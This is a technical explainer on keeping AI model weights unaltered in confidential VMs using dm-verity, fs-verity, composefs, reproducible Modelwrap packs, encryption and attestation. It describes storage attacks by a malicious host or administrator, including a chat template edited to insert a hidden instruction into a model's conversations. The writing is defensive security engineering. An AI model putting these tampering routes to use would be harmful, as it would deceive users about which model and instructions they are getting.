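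check_at_most_once is the most tempting of these options, because it looks like a harmless way to save time. dm-verity keeps one bit for each data block, about 1.9 MB in total for the Gemma pack, and sets the bit when the block first passes. After that it returns the block without hashing it. Hash blocks still go through a check whenever they come from the disk. The option is meant for machines with little memory or processing power. It leaves the same gap as hashing a file once at startup, because the host can supply an altered block after the kernel has dropped the genuine one.

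The option also saves no time when a server reads each block from the disk only once, since dm-verity still checks every first read. It speeds up only repeat reads, which it leaves open to attack. Even a GPU server may read blocks twice, for instance if the inference program crashes and restarts while the VM keeps running, or if a startup script reads the whole file before the loader does. The option should therefore be off in a confidential VM.

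A customer can learn which settings apply by inspecting the measured code that opens the volume. The kernel can also report them to its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a subsystem that records hashes and settings. Patocka's code prepares a line for IMA that includes the root hash, whether check_at_most_once is on, and any non-default corruption setting. The record helps only if something outside the VM receives and checks it.

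### An administrator who replaces the mapping

All of these checks work only while reads go through dm-verity. The root user inside the VM can rearrange virtual disks, and for years this included removing dm-verity from a running system.

The device mapper keeps a table for each virtual disk, which records the kind of device and its settings. Root could load a new table that replaced dm-verity with dm-linear, which only passes reads on to another device. The virtual disk kept its name and contents, but nothing checked the data until the next reboot.

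NVD's *CVE-2022-2503 Detail*, in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the problem as a way to bypass LoadPin, a kernel feature that accepts kernel modules and firmware only from a trusted filesystem. Without dm-verity, root could alter that filesystem and load untrusted modules. According to GCVE (2022), another vulnerability database, this let root run arbitrary code in the kernel.

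On a model server, the attack would need an administrator in the VM and someone who controls the disk, though these could be the same person. The administrator replaces the table, whoever controls the disk alters the weights, and the administrator restarts the inference program, which loads the altered weights from the usual path. The attestation report still shows the original root hash because the processor took the launch measurement before the attack.

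Sarthak Kukreti's patch, in effect a one-line change, marks dm-verity as immutable, so the device mapper refuses a new table that would change the device to another type. Sampaio (2023) rates the flaw as medium severity in Red Hat's record, *CVE-2022-2503 kernel*, and lists the first release candidate of Linux 5.19 as the version with the fix.

The patch closes only one route. Its description covers changing from dm-verity to a different type of device, but does not mention replacing one dm-verity table with another that has a different root hash. Root also has simpler options, such as mounting another filesystem over the model's directory or starting the inference program with a different path. Tinfoil includes the root hash in the directory name, but this does not prevent something else from being mounted there.

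The practical defense is to have no such administrator. NVIDIA's reference design disables SSH and interactive login in the VM image and requires separate approval for any emergency access. The measurements cover the image, so turning login back on would change them. A customer can inspect the published image to confirm that it offers no ordinary way to log in. Software flaws are harder to rule out. An attacker who gained root through a bug in the inference server could replace the weights in the same ways without changing the launch measurement.

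## How fs-verity protects single files

fs-verity gives each protected file its own hash tree, so a server can add or delete a protected model without rebuilding anything else on the disk. The tree covers only the file's contents, so other software has to check the rest.

### Turning protection on

Suppose a server has downloaded a weight file of 5,000,000,000 bytes to a disk formatted with ext4, a common Linux filesystem. To protect the file, a program makes the ioctl system call FS_IOC_ENABLE_VERITY and supplies the hash algorithm, the block size and, optionally, a salt. The kernel then reads the whole file, builds the hash tree, writes it to disk and marks the file as protected.

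According to Biggers, the program needs write permission for the file but must have opened it read-only, and no program may have it open for writing. While the kernel builds the tree, attempts to open the file for writing fail, so the contents can't change partway through. Building the tree can take a long time for a large file. If someone kills the program before the tree is finished, the file stays unchanged and unprotected.

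Once the call succeeds, no program can write to the file or shorten it, whatever its permissions, and the kernel has no call that removes the protection. Programs can still rename the file, delete it, link to it or change its owner. Updating a protected file therefore means writing a new one, protecting it and renaming it over the old one.

Three filesystems support fs-verity, and they store the tree in two different ways:

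| Filesystem | Supported since | Where it keeps the tree |
|---|---|---|
| ext4 | Linux 5.4 | Past the end of the file, from the next multiple of 64 KiB |
| f2fs (designed for flash storage) | Linux 5.4 | The same place as ext4 |
| btrfs | Linux 5.15 | In separate records in the filesystem's own index |

The filesystem stores the tree past the end of the file. Programs cannot see anything there, and a protected file cannot grow, so nothing overwrites the tree. For the 5 GB file, the tree starts at byte 5,000,003,584 and takes up about 39 MB. An administrator must first enable fs-verity on an ext4 or f2fs filesystem, usually when formatting it.

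A disk that caches models tends to fill up, and fs-verity's Merkle trees take up space too. Kernel Dispatch's *Btrfs fixes zoned RAID hang and multiple corruption risks* (2026) describes a bug that btrfs developers fixed in September. If the disk ran out of space while the kernel was enabling fs-verity, the clean-up could fail for the same reason, which forced the whole filesystem into read-only mode.

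### The file digest and its descriptor

A second system call, FS_IOC_MEASURE_VERITY, returns the fs-verity file digest, which is the hash of a 256-byte record called the descriptor. The kernel reads the descriptor from the disk when a program opens the file. The call takes the same time for a 5 KB file as for a 5 GB file because the kernel does not read the file's contents.

For the 5 GB file, with SHA-256, 4,096-byte blocks and no salt, the descriptor contains:

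| Field | Size in bytes | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Format version | 1 | 1 |
| Hash algorithm | 1 | 1, the code for SHA-256 |
| Block size, as a power of two | 1 | 12 |
| Salt length | 1 | 0 |
| Reserved | 4 | Zeros |
| File size | 8 | 5,000,000,000 |
| Root hash of the tree | 64 | The 32-byte root hash, then zeros |
| Salt | 32 | Zeros |
| Reserved | 144 | Zeros |

The file size in the descriptor distinguishes files that have the same root hash. A large file has the same root hash as a small file that is a copy of its top hash block, and dm-verity leaves it to whoever opens the volume to tell the two apart. Padding can also produce matching root hashes, because fs-verity fills the last block of a file with zeros before hashing it. For example, a 5,000-byte file has the same root hash as an 8,192-byte file made up of those 5,000 bytes followed by 3,192 zeros. In both cases, the sizes in the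 descriptors differ, so the file digests differ. The kernel also refuses to open a protected file if its size in the filesystem's records does not match the size in the descriptor.

The constant-time call returns a digest of the contents that the kernel will accept on later reads, but it doesn't check that the disk holds those contents. If the data on disk has been altered, the program gets an error only when it reads the altered part. This is the same input/output error or bus error as with dm-verity.

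The digest also depends on the hash algorithm, the block size and the salt, so the same weights can have many valid fs-verity digests. None of them equals the ordinary SHA-256 hash of the file. A developer who publishes digests for others to check must also publish these settings or use the usual ones. Anyone with a copy of the file can compute its digest with the fs-verity command-line tool, without enabling fs-verity on the file.

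As with dm-verity, the kernel checks data each time it reads it from the disk. It also checks holes, which are stretches of zeros that a filesystem leaves out to save space. The filesystem normally fills in holes without reading the disk, but Biggers explains that it must pass these zeros to fs-verity too, because an attacker could otherwise turn part of a file into a hole and avoid the check. On an encrypted ext4 or f2fs filesystem, the kernel decrypts the data before checking it, so the digest stays the same on machines with different encryption keys.

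### What the digest leaves out

The file digest does not cover the file's name, folder, owner, permissions or timestamps, or the other files in the folder. With dm-verity, the root hash covers all of this because it is in the image.

File names matter for models because a checkpoint is a folder of files with different roles. Besides the weights, it usually contains a configuration file, the tokenizer (which splits text into tokens) and often a template that arranges a conversation into the format the model expects. Suppose a server hosts two models, and its startup program accepts any file whose digest is on an approved list. A host could give one model the other's template. The check would pass because that template is on the list, but the model might now receive its instructions in a format it was not trained on. The list therefore has to tie each digest to a path.

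The host could also add files to the folder. A loader that opens every .safetensors file there would open the added ones too, and the digests of the genuine files would not change. The startup program should compare the whole folder with the list and refuse to start if it finds anything not on the list.

fs-verity also does not require any file to have protection. An unprotected file opens normally, and reading it produces no warning.

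### When the host controls the whole disk

On a phone, the operating system usually controls its own storage, but the host of a confidential VM can rewrite any part of the disk it supplies, including the filesystem's records. The kernel never lets a program inside the VM write to a protected file, but it cannot stop someone from editing the disk from outside.

The simplest attack is to replace a protected file with an unprotected one. The host writes altered weights to the disk and clears the mark that identifies the file as protected. The kernel then treats it as an ordinary file and returns the altered weights without an error. Biggers responds in the documentation that trusted software has to check the files and must consider any file without fs-verity inauthentic. The measuring call returns an error instead of a digest for such a file, but an unmodified inference server never makes the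 call, so it would load the altered weights.

The check also has to apply to the file that the server loads. If a startup program checks every digest and exits before the server opens the same paths, the kernel may drop its record of a file from memory in between. The kernel will then read the record from the disk again, and the host can supply one for an unprotected file. The startup program can prevent this by keeping every file open until the server has opened it, so that the verified record stays in memory. A loader that checks digests itself can instead measure and read each file without closing it in between.

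A careful startup program still cannot protect the kernel's filesystem code. The VM's kernel has to read the superblock, folders and lists of block positions to find a file, and fs-verity checks none of them. Filesystem code is large and complicated, and if it has a bug, a malformed record could let the host run code inside the VM's kernel before fs-verity has checked anything. dm-verity checks these records like any other data, so the filesystem code reads only what the image's builder wrote.

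An operator can reduce this exposure by putting the filesystem on an encrypted volume that also detects modification, and keeping the key inside the VM. The host then cannot forge records, though it may still be able to restore old ones.

### Software that compares the digest

fs-verity enforces whatever digest a file has. Something else must decide whether it is the right one, and the documentation describes several options.

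The most direct option is trusted code in user space, outside the kernel. In a confidential VM, this would be a startup program in the measured image. It gets each file's fs-verity digest and compares it with the expected digest for that path. It could instead verify a developer's signature on the digest, but a signature shows only that the developer approved the file at some time, so an older signed release would also pass.

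IMA, the kernel subsystem that records hashes, can do the comparison without any change to the server. An administrator writes a policy that sets which files IMA hashes and whether it logs or enforces the hashes. IMA normally hashes whole files, but it can use fs-verity digests instead, which avoids reading a large weight file in advance. Its enforcing mode, called appraisal, requires a valid signature stored with the file. Policies can apply when a program opens a file for reading, so they can cover weights as well as programs. But appraisal still has the weaknesses of signatures. The signature covers the digest but not the path, so the host can swap one signed file for another.

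Integrity Policy Enforcement (IPE), a newer kernel feature, is not suited to protecting model weights. An IPE policy can allow or block an operation based on a file's fs-verity digest or built-in signature, but its rules cover only running programs and loading files such as modules and firmware into the kernel, not ordinary data reads. A policy can therefore stop an altered inference server from starting, but it cannot stop a genuine server from reading altered weights.

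fs-verity also has signatures of its own. The program that enables protection can pass the kernel a signature of the file digest, and the kernel verifies it each time a program opens the file. Biggers warns developers to take great care with this feature and lists several weaknesses:

- The kernel doesn't require files to have fs-verity in the first place, so trusted code still has to check for it. That code could just as well verify a signature itself.
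- Every trusted key is valid for every protected file on the system. An administrator cannot accept one developer's key only for that developer's model.
- A setting that requires signatures on protected files applies to the whole system, so it works only if every program that uses fs-verity agrees to it.
- A program can add the signature only while enabling protection. Changing it later means creating the file again.
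- The signatures and certificates use PKCS#7 and X.509, old and complicated formats whose parsers have often had security flaws. The kernel also ignores the dates on which certificates expire.

For a model server, a list of expected digests in the measured settings is simpler than any kind of signature. It needs no keys, and it identifies exact files.

### Which kinds of storage suit fs-verity

Biggers states that fs-verity does not replace dm-verity and that read-only filesystems should still use dm-verity. By that rule, weights that a server mounts at startup and never changes belong in a dm-verity image. Another reason to use dm-verity for them is that fs-verity is more exposed to a malicious host.

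A model cache suits fs-verity better than dm-verity. Some servers offer dozens of models, download each one when a customer first asks for it, and delete those that nobody has used recently. Such a server would need a separate image and virtual disk for each model with dm-verity, but only one writable disk with fs-verity.

fs-verity also helps when versions of a model share files. If a developer corrects the conversation template of a 60 GB model and leaves the weights alone, a new dm-verity image would contain all 60 GB again. With fs-verity, the server stores one new file of a few kilobytes, and both versions use the same protected weight files. Adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust one large model for different tasks, can share that model's protected files in the same way.

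If the host controls the disk that holds the cache, it can alter a downloaded file before fs-verity protects it. The server writes the file to the disk and then enables fs-verity, and the kernel reads the file back to build the tree. Parts of the file may have left the page cache by then, so the kernel may read them from the host's disk. If the host has changed those parts, the kernel builds a valid tree over altered weights. The server therefore has to compare the digest with an expected value after enabling fs-verity, even if it checked the download as it arrived.

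### Practical limits

The kernel builds the tree on the machine that will use the file, so if a thousand servers use the file, each has to read and hash all of it. For the 5 GB file, that means about 1.2 million hashes per server. With dm-verity, one machine can build the tree once and send it to all thousand servers along with the weights. Biggers recounts that the original fs-verity design allowed prebuilt trees, but the developers removed that option to simplify the interface. They reasoned that people install most files once and use them many times, and that modern processors hash data fairly quickly.

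Another call, available since Linux 5.12, reads the tree back out of a protected file. A tool that builds ext4 images can use it to include protected files in an image, so an operator can avoid the hashing by distributing a complete filesystem. If the filesystem will be read-only, though, dm-verity would protect more of it.

Copying or backing up a protected file produces an unprotected one, because an ordinary copy contains the data but not the Merkle tree. An operator who moves a model cache to a new disk has to enable fs-verity on every file again, and a check that only looks for known file names and sizes would not detect a file they missed.

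Direct reads of a protected file fall back to cached reads, so a loader that uses direct reads to save memory fills the page cache with weights it may never read again. fs-verity also rules out DAX, which lets programs access certain storage as if it were memory, because DAX would bypass the check.

Only local filesystems currently support fs-verity, so a folder of weights on a network file server cannot use it. Nothing in the design prevents network filesystems from adding support later.

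### One digest for a sharded model

Developers usually split a large model's weights into files of a few gigabytes each, called shards. The 60 GB model might have twelve shards, plus several small files. fs-verity gives each file its own digest, so this model has about twenty digests instead of one.

One solution is a manifest, a text file that lists every path and its digest. The hash of the manifest then identifies the whole model. But the startup program must do all the checks described above, and a mistake in it could leave a file unprotected.

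composefs, an open-source project that developers at Red Hat started for container and operating system images, moves this work into the kernel. It separates the names of files from their contents. The contents go into a folder on an ordinary writable filesystem, where each file has fs-verity enabled and a name derived from its digest. The names, folders, sizes, owners and permissions go into a small read-only image in the EROFS format. For each large file, the image contains the expected digest and the location of the contents, but not the contents themselves. A model with twenty files needs an image of some kilobytes.

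The image file has fs-verity protection too, and its digest stands for the whole model. Loading a shard then goes as follows:

1. At startup, composefs compares the digest of the image with the expected one and mounts the image if they match.
2. The server opens a shard by name. overlayfs, a Linux filesystem that combines several folders into one, looks up the name in the image and finds the expected digest.
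3. overlayfs opens the file with the contents and compares its fs-verity digest with the expected one. If they differ, or if the file has no protection, the server gets an error.
4. The server reads the shard, and fs-verity checks each block against the tree.

The image's digest covers the digests of all the shards, so it acts like one more level on top of their hash trees. The image also ties each digest to a path and fixes the list of files, which prevents the swapped template and the extra shard. Overlayfs compares digests every time a program opens a file, which closes the gap between the startup check and the server opening the files, without any changes to the server.

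Two versions of a model have separate images but share any identical contents. In the corrected-template example, the second version adds one small file and one small image to the disk.

The measured startup code has to request the comparison when it mounts the model, because overlayfs ignores the digests by default and the files would look the same whether or not the digests were checked.

composefs does not remove the exposure of the kernel's filesystem code. The names that the server sees come from a verified image, but the contents still sit on ext4 or btrfs, whose records the host can write. An operator can keep the small image inside the measured VM image, so that it does not come from the host's disk at all, but the VM still has to mount the large disk to reach the weights.

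### XFS support

XFS, the default filesystem of Red Hat Enterprise Linux, did not support fs-verity at the start of 2026. *fs-verity support for XFS with post EOF merkle tree* (Albershteyn, 2026) follows ext4 in storing the Merkle tree past the end of the file. Unlike ext4, it leaves out hash blocks that would contain only the hashes of all-zero data blocks, and the kernel recreates them when it needs them. The patches also make the kernel notify monitoring programs when a block fails verification. Albershteyn tested XFS underneath overlayfs, the combination that composefs would use.

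The work touched code several filesystems share, so the maintainers agreed to merge it in parts. In June, Brauner submitted the shared groundwork for Linux 7.2 (*vfs iomap*, 2026). These changes let the kernel check data on ordinary reads through iomap, the layer XFS uses for file access, and write the tree past the end of a file.

That groundwork does not let anyone protect a file on XFS. Albershteyn left the mark for protected files and the system calls to a later patch series. Under that series, older kernels could mount an XFS disk that contains protected files only in read-only mode. *AI Trajectory* (2026), a log from the automated kernel-testing service syzbot, records a review of these patches on July 11, after the period for adding features to Linux 7.2 had ended. The earliest version that could include them is Linux 7.3, which came out on October 18, according to *Linux 7.3 is the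 biggest kernel ever* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026). That version may not include them, but operators can test for support by trying to protect a small file, since the call fails with the error ENOTTY on a filesystem that does not implement fs-verity.

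## Packing a checkpoint into a reproducible image

Nobody can tell from a root hash which weights produced it. Tinfoil could pack altered weights and publish their root hash under the name Gemma 4 31B. The VM would enforce that hash and the attestation report would cover it, but customers would still get the wrong model. To rule this out, someone outside Tinfoil has to download Google's published weights, pack them and get the same root hash.

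Packing the same checkpoint files twice must give exactly the same bytes. A build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, tools and instructions can recreate the result bit for bit, a definition that Dangerzone's *Reproducing the reproducible images* (2026) takes from the Reproducible Builds project. Red Hat (2026) explains why this matters for container images. A builder can publish a harmless list of an image's contents and still slip malware into the image, but a user who rebuilds it will notice the difference.

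Remote attestation shows that a machine has not changed, but a match with a reference value means little if nobody can check where that value came from. *Reproducible builds for confidential computing*, a 2024 FOSDEM talk, slightly overstates the problem in its subtitle, which calls remote attestation worthless without reproducible builds. A public log doesn't fix the problem. Tinfoil acknowledges that its log proves which VM image its build system produced, but not that the image matches the published source code.

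### Why two images of the same files differ

With default settings, packing tools rarely produce the same root hash twice, even from identical files on one computer. Several things vary between runs:

| What varies | Where it ends up | Does the root hash change? |
|---|---|---|
| File timestamps, owners and permissions | The filesystem's records | Yes |
| Time of packing | The EROFS superblock | Yes |
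| Order in which the tool processes the files | The position of each file in the image | Yes |
| Random identifier of the filesystem | The EROFS superblock | Yes |
| Random salt | The hash of every block | Yes, even if the images are identical |
| Random identifier of the dm-verity volume | The dm-verity superblock | No, but the packs differ |
| Tool versions | Layout, padding and default settings | Often |

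If one timestamp differs by a second, the root hash is completely different, and nobody can tell from the hash that the difference is harmless. The packing tool therefore has to hold constant the timestamps and every other input that could vary between builds.

Most sources of variation between builds have simple remedies. pkg.go.dev's *verity* (2026) documents a Go package that packs software modules into EROFS images. Its packing command sets timestamps to a fixed moment in June 2025, clears the filesystem's identifier and leaves out extended attributes, which are extra labels some systems attach to files.

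### From a repository to a model pack

Modelwrap turns a repository on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, into a model pack. According to Tinfoil, it goes through these steps:

1. The user names a repository and a commit, such as google/gemma-4-31B-it at commit 419b2efe. A commit hash identifies one fixed state of the repository, while a branch name would lead to different files after the developer's next upload.
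2. Modelwrap downloads the files and compares them with Hugging Face's checksums.
3. It puts the files into a standard directory structure.
4. It writes the directory into an EROFS image.
5. It runs veritysetup, which builds the hash tree with the fixed parameters. The image and the tree together form one file with the extension .mpk.
6. It writes the pack's identifying string to a small .info file.

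Packing takes minutes, even for very large models. To check Gemma, a customer runs the same command, which needs roughly 125 GB of free disk space for the download and the pack, and compares the new root hash with the one in Tinfoil's configuration. Not every customer has to do this, because a single customer who got a different root hash could alert the others, and anyone could repeat the rebuild.

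The checksums and the files both come from Hugging Face, so the checksums can detect a damaged download but not a site that serves everyone the same altered weights. A matching root hash shows that the pack contains what Hugging Face distributes under that commit, but not whether Google uploaded it.

### Identifiers and salt from the model's name

Modelwrap computes the volume's identifier and salt from the model's name and commit, so two people who pack the same commit get the same values.

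That identifier is a UUID, a 128-bit number that software normally picks at random. Modelwrap uses version 5 of the format, which hashes a name together with a fixed prefix, keeps 128 bits of the result and overwrites a few of them with markers. The identifier for Gemma is 59fe9787-ed93-577a-9fd9-a7804c932a11, and the 5 at the start of the third group marks the version. Encrypted packs also need identifiers for a disk and a partition, which Modelwrap derives the same way.

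As a result, the root hash depends on the repository's name and commit as well as its contents. If someone copies Gemma's repository to another account without changing the files, the salt changes, and so does the root hash. The root hash also changes if Google corrects a typo in the repository's description, because the correction creates a new commit. Two services with different root hashes may therefore be running the same weights.

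### Fixed tools and pack schemas

Tool versions are harder to control, and a new release of the EROFS tools might arrange the same files differently. Modelwrap therefore runs the packing in a container, which packages the tools with the libraries they need. AWS recommends this approach for reproducible builds and advises pinning the container's base image by its hash. A version label is not enough because a publisher can move it to a different image.

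Tinfoil puts the hash of the container image into each release of the modelwrap command. The container includes version 1.8.6 of the EROFS tools and version 2.7.5 of cryptsetup, which provides veritysetup. Both come from a dated Debian archive, so rebuilding the container later should install the same versions. Tinfoil also pins the download tool and its Python libraries by hash. The `--local` option skips the container, but the root hash then depends on the software installed on the user's computer.

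Matching root hashes don't prove that the weights are unmodified, because Tinfoil also made the container that packs them. If the packing program changed some weights, it would change them the same way for everybody, and the hashes would still match. A skeptic can inspect the source code or, more directly, mount the pack they have rebuilt on their own disk and compare each file with a copy downloaded by other means.

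Freezing the tools forever would also be a problem, because Tinfoil may need to fix bugs or improve the layout. But if a new release laid out the files differently, nobody could use it to reproduce the root hashes of older packs. Tinfoil now handles this with numbered pack schemas. Each schema is a frozen specification of the file layout and the filesystem tools. The configuration can state which schema a pack uses, with schema 1 as the default, and a user rebuilds the pack with the same number:

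`modelwrap --schema 2 google/gemma-4-31B-it@419b2efe421994fdfd3394e621983d4cc511cd4f`

The dm-verity settings are the same in every schema, so a running VM can ignore the schema number. It matters only to people rebuilding the pack, who will probably get a different root hash if they use the wrong schema, even with the right weights. Tinfoil's documentation shows the same Gemma reference under schema 1 and schema 2. At least one of these is presumably a placeholder, so a mismatch is a reason to try the other schema before suspecting misconduct.

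### The published reference

The configuration file stores the pack's identifying string in a field called `mpk`, with underscores between the parts. For Gemma they are:

| Part | Value | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Root hash | 0900ca6b913db0036792149d3ea5862986d66a6964b010e998f56fbb7e1276ab | The value that every read has to lead back to |
| Offset | 62578683904 | The length of the image in bytes, which also gives the position of the hash tree |
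| Identifier | 59fe9787-ed93-577a-9fd9-a7804c932a11 | A label for the volume, which plays no part in the hash check |

The string does not include the salt, which the VM derives from the name and commit in the `repo` field next to it. If someone edits `repo` and leaves `mpk` alone, the salt will be wrong and every read will fail.

### Files other than weights

The root hash also covers the tokenizer, the configuration files and the chat template. These are a tiny part of a 62.6 GB pack, but changing them is a much easier way to alter a model's behavior than editing billions of weights.

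A chat template is a short program that runs on every conversation. An attacker could add one line that inserts a hidden instruction, such as one to recommend a certain product, and the weights would still match Google's exactly. Swapping two entries in the tokenizer would make the model read one word as another. The configuration files set values such as the number of layers and how the model tracks word positions. A wrong value may cause an obvious failure or only make the model worse at long documents.

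Some repositories also contain Python code that the inference server can run while loading the model. An attacker who changes this code could take control of the server.

The pack does not cover the options the operator sets when starting the inference server. For example, vLLM can be told to use a different chat template, shorten the context window (the amount of text the model can take into account) or quantize the weights as it loads them, and all of these options work on a genuine pack. In Tinfoil's design, the start command is in the same configuration file as the root hash, so customers can read it.

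### Private weights

If a company keeps its weights secret, only those with access to them, such as an auditor, can rebuild the pack. Modelwrap can pack a local folder. The folder has no Hugging Face commit, so Modelwrap hashes its contents and uses the hash as the revision.

To keep the weights secret from the hosting company, the developer also has to encrypt the pack. Modelwrap first builds the ordinary pack, including its hash tree, and then encrypts all of it into a disk image with one partition and the extension .emwp. The unencrypted .mpk file stays in the same output folder, so the developer has to be careful to upload the .emwp file instead.

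When the VM reads the weights, the data passes through the layers in the opposite order:

disk → dm-crypt (decrypts) → dm-verity (checks) → EROFS → inference server

dm-crypt is the kernel's disk encryption feature. Like dm-verity, it presents a virtual disk, so dm-verity can use the decrypted disk as its source without any changes.

The cipher is AES-XTS. AES encrypts 16 bytes at a time, and XTS is a way of applying it to disks so that equal data in different places looks different. It uses two keys of 32 bytes each, K₁ and K₂. For the 16-byte block P at position j in sector n:

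C = AES(K₁, P ⊕ M) ⊕ M,  where M = AES(K₂, n) · αʲ

Here ⊕ is bitwise exclusive or, and M is a mask that depends on the position. Multiplying M by the constant α gives the next block's mask. The encrypted data is exactly as long as the original, so the .emwp file is only about 1 MB larger than the plain pack, mostly because of the space before the partition.

Modelwrap does not use one key for everything. The developer keeps a 64-byte master key, and Modelwrap derives a separate key for each pack with HKDF, a standard method for deriving keys from a secret:

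pack key = HKDF(master key, root hash and partition identifier, fixed label)

Separate keys matter because AES-XTS always encrypts the same data at the same position to the same ciphertext under a given key. If a developer encrypted two versions of a model with one key, the host could compare the files and see which parts had changed. With Modelwrap, different weights have a different root hash and therefore a different key, so comparing the files doesn't reveal what changed.

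The VM runs the same derivation, apparently after receiving the master key. If so, a VM that leaked the master key would expose every pack encrypted under it. A developer with several valuable models might prefer to give each its own master key.

### Releasing the key

After a successful attestation, a key service that the developer trusts sends the key over a connection that ends inside the VM. The VM image cannot contain the key because the host can read the image.

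The measurements the service accepts determine which software may see the weights, so accepting those of an inference server that copies its weights to the internet would defeat the encryption. In NVIDIA's reference design, changing even a driver or startup script changes the measurements, and the service withholds production keys until someone approves the new values.

Key services of this kind are not specific to AI. All Systems Go!'s *Disk encryption using attestation for Confidential VMs* covers one that stores the key to a VM's system disk. The VM generates a random key on its first boot and must prove its identity to retrieve it on later boots. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes work with Tinfoil on encrypted container images, another format for distributing encrypted weights.

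Tinfoil also limits access inside the VM. An ordinary pack is visible to every container by default, but an encrypted one is visible only to containers listed in the configuration.

### Why encryption does not detect tampering

A host without the key can still corrupt encrypted weights, because AES-XTS decryption never fails. If the host changes any bit of a 16-byte block, the VM decrypts that block to 16 random-looking bytes without reporting an error. *Confidential virtual machine storage attack scenarios* (Red Hat, 2026) points out that dm-crypt has no integrity check by default, so this corruption goes undetected, although the host cannot choose the resulting data.

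How much harm this does depends on the format of the weights. At two bytes per weight, a damaged block contains eight weights. In bfloat16, a common two-byte format, a random value has about a 42% chance of having a magnitude above a million, while real weights are mostly smaller than one. The model would probably start producing nonsense, and people would notice. With four-bit weights, the block holds 32 values, and every possible bit pattern is an ordinary weight, so the model keeps working but gets slightly worse. An attacker who controls the host and can also send prompts to the model could try different corruptions and keep the ones that have the effect they want.

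Linux offers authenticated disk encryption, which stores a check value for each sector. Red Hat notes that this is still marked experimental in cryptsetup, and that it does not stop a host from restoring an old sector together with its old check value. Red Hat sees no good remedy for such replays in Linux at present. Model packs avoid them because the root hash fixes one exact version.

### Why the hash tree is inside the encryption

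If the hash tree is published, anyone can test a guess about the data by hashing it and comparing the result, even though nobody can work backwards from a hash to the data. The lowest level of the tree has one hash for every 4,096 bytes, and the salt isn't secret because it comes from the model's name and revision.

Suppose a company fine-tunes Gemma and leaves some layers unchanged. With a readable tree, the host could hash blocks of the public Gemma weights using the company's salt and look for matches. It would soon learn which model the company started from and which layers it trained. (The weights may line up differently with the block boundaries, but there are only 4,096 possible alignments to try.)

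The host could also recover some of the changed weights. If fine-tuning altered one weight in a block of 2,048, the new block has about 134 million possible values, which an ordinary computer can test in minutes. Short secrets in configuration files are at risk for the same reason. Encrypting the hash tree along with the data prevents these leaks.

The other option is to encrypt the image first and build the tree over the encrypted data. That tree could be public, because the host already has the data it describes, and dm-verity would reject altered data before it is decrypted. But the root hash would then depend on the key. Encrypting the same weights with a new key would change the root hash, and an auditor who had the weights but not the key could not recompute it. The root hash also would not determine what the server reads, since the same encrypted data decrypts to something else under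 another key. Modelwrap builds the tree before encrypting, so its root hash always identifies the contents of the model.

### What a public root hash reveals

A private model's root hash is still public in Tinfoil's system. Tinfoil's *Configuration reference* requires the configuration file to be in a public repository, where anyone can read the `mpk` value and the model's name.

The offset reveals the image's size to within 4,096 bytes. An image of 62.6 GB suggests about 31 billion parameters at two bytes each, or twice as many at one byte. The repository's history shows when the company changed its model. The name can also be revealing, because Modelwrap uses a local folder's name unless the developer supplies another.

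The root hash also lets people confirm a complete guess at the image's contents. Someone who suspects that a company's "proprietary" model is an unmodified public one can pack the public files under the company's published name and revision and compare root hashes. Unlike the full tree, the root hash doesn't help anyone recover the weights piece by piece, because a single wrong byte anywhere gives an unrelated value.

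### Encryption headers that the host can alter

Modelwrap hardcodes its cipher, key length and sector size. LUKS2 stores such settings in a header on the disk, which led to the null-cipher flaws that Trail of Bits found in eight confidential computing systems.

A LUKS2 header contains the disk's main key, which is itself encrypted with a passphrase, and the names of the ciphers for both the key and the data. A null cipher returns its input unchanged, and Trail of Bits describes two ways to use it:

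- The host prepares its own disk and names the null cipher as the one that protects the main key. Any passphrase then opens the disk, so the host needs to know nothing about the VM's secrets. The VM enters its real passphrase, succeeds, and writes confidential data to a disk that the host can read.
- The host takes the header of a disk that the VM has already encrypted and leaves the protected key alone. It changes only the cipher for the data. The VM's passphrase works as usual, but the VM now reads and writes without encryption.

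The cryptsetup maintainers replied that LUKS was never meant to protect its header against this kind of attacker, and that older disks need the null cipher. Version 2.8.1 blocks the first method when the passphrase isn't empty, but still allows the second.

INCIBE's *CVE-2025-58356* lists the flaw in Constellation, one of the affected systems, with a severity of 8.3 out of 10. Seven of the eight projects released fixes. The eighth, Confidential Containers, said nobody was using the affected code in production. Trail of Bits saw no sign that anyone had exploited the flaws.

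All the fixes depend on copying the header into the VM's protected memory before checking it, since the host could otherwise change it between the check and its use. Two projects then verify a keyed hash of the header, which only someone with the key could have produced. The other five check that each setting has an allowed value. Trail of Bits prefers the keyed hash because it rules out any change.

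The null cipher would not leak anything from a disk that holds only weights, because the VM never writes to that disk. But it would remove the only limit on a host that tampers with encrypted weights, by letting the host supply an unencrypted model of its choice. A VM that relied on encryption alone would load that model. In an encrypted model pack, dm-verity would reject it even if the encryption layer accepted it.

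The VM still reads one structure that the host can alter, the partition table, which shows where the encrypted data begins. If the host changes that location, the VM decrypts the wrong bytes and they fail dm-verity's check.

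## Tying the root hash to the boot measurement

Anyone who rebuilds a model pack learns the root hash of the published weights, but they still need evidence that the machine answering their requests enforces it. That evidence comes from a chain of checks that starts in the customer's software and ends at a single block of weights on the disk.

### From the client to a data block

Tinfoil keeps the root hash in a file called tinfoil-config.yml, which also lists the containers to run and the resources they need. Two further hashes connect this file to the attestation report. If R is the root hash, then:

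F = SHA-256(configuration file containing R)

M = measurement of the firmware, the kernel, the initrd and a command line containing F

The processor signs M as part of the attestation report. Changing one byte of the weights changes R, which changes F, which changes M.

Nobody can work out the root hash R from the boot measurement M, so the customer needs a reference value calculated from the same inputs. When Tinfoil releases a configuration, an automated job on GitHub calculates the expected measurement, signs it and records it in Sigstore's public log. The customer can read R in that release's configuration file.

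For a direct connection to the model's VM, the checks are:

| Who checks | Comparison | Result of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's software | The report's signature against the processor maker's certificates | It sends no data |
| Customer's software | M against the reference value | It sends no data |
| Customer's software | The connection's key against the key in the report | It sends no data |
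| Boot program in the VM | The configuration file against F | Startup should stop before the service runs |
| Boot program in the VM | Each GPU's own attestation against NVIDIA's requirements | Startup stops |
| Kernel in the VM | Each block from the pack against R | The read fails, so the model cannot load |

Suppose a host wants to serve a cheaper model under this configuration. If it attaches a disk with other weights, the kernel rejects the blocks. If it also edits the root hash in the configuration file, the boot program finds that the file no longer matches F. If it then puts the new file's hash on the command line, everything inside the VM works, but M changes and the customer's software does not connect.

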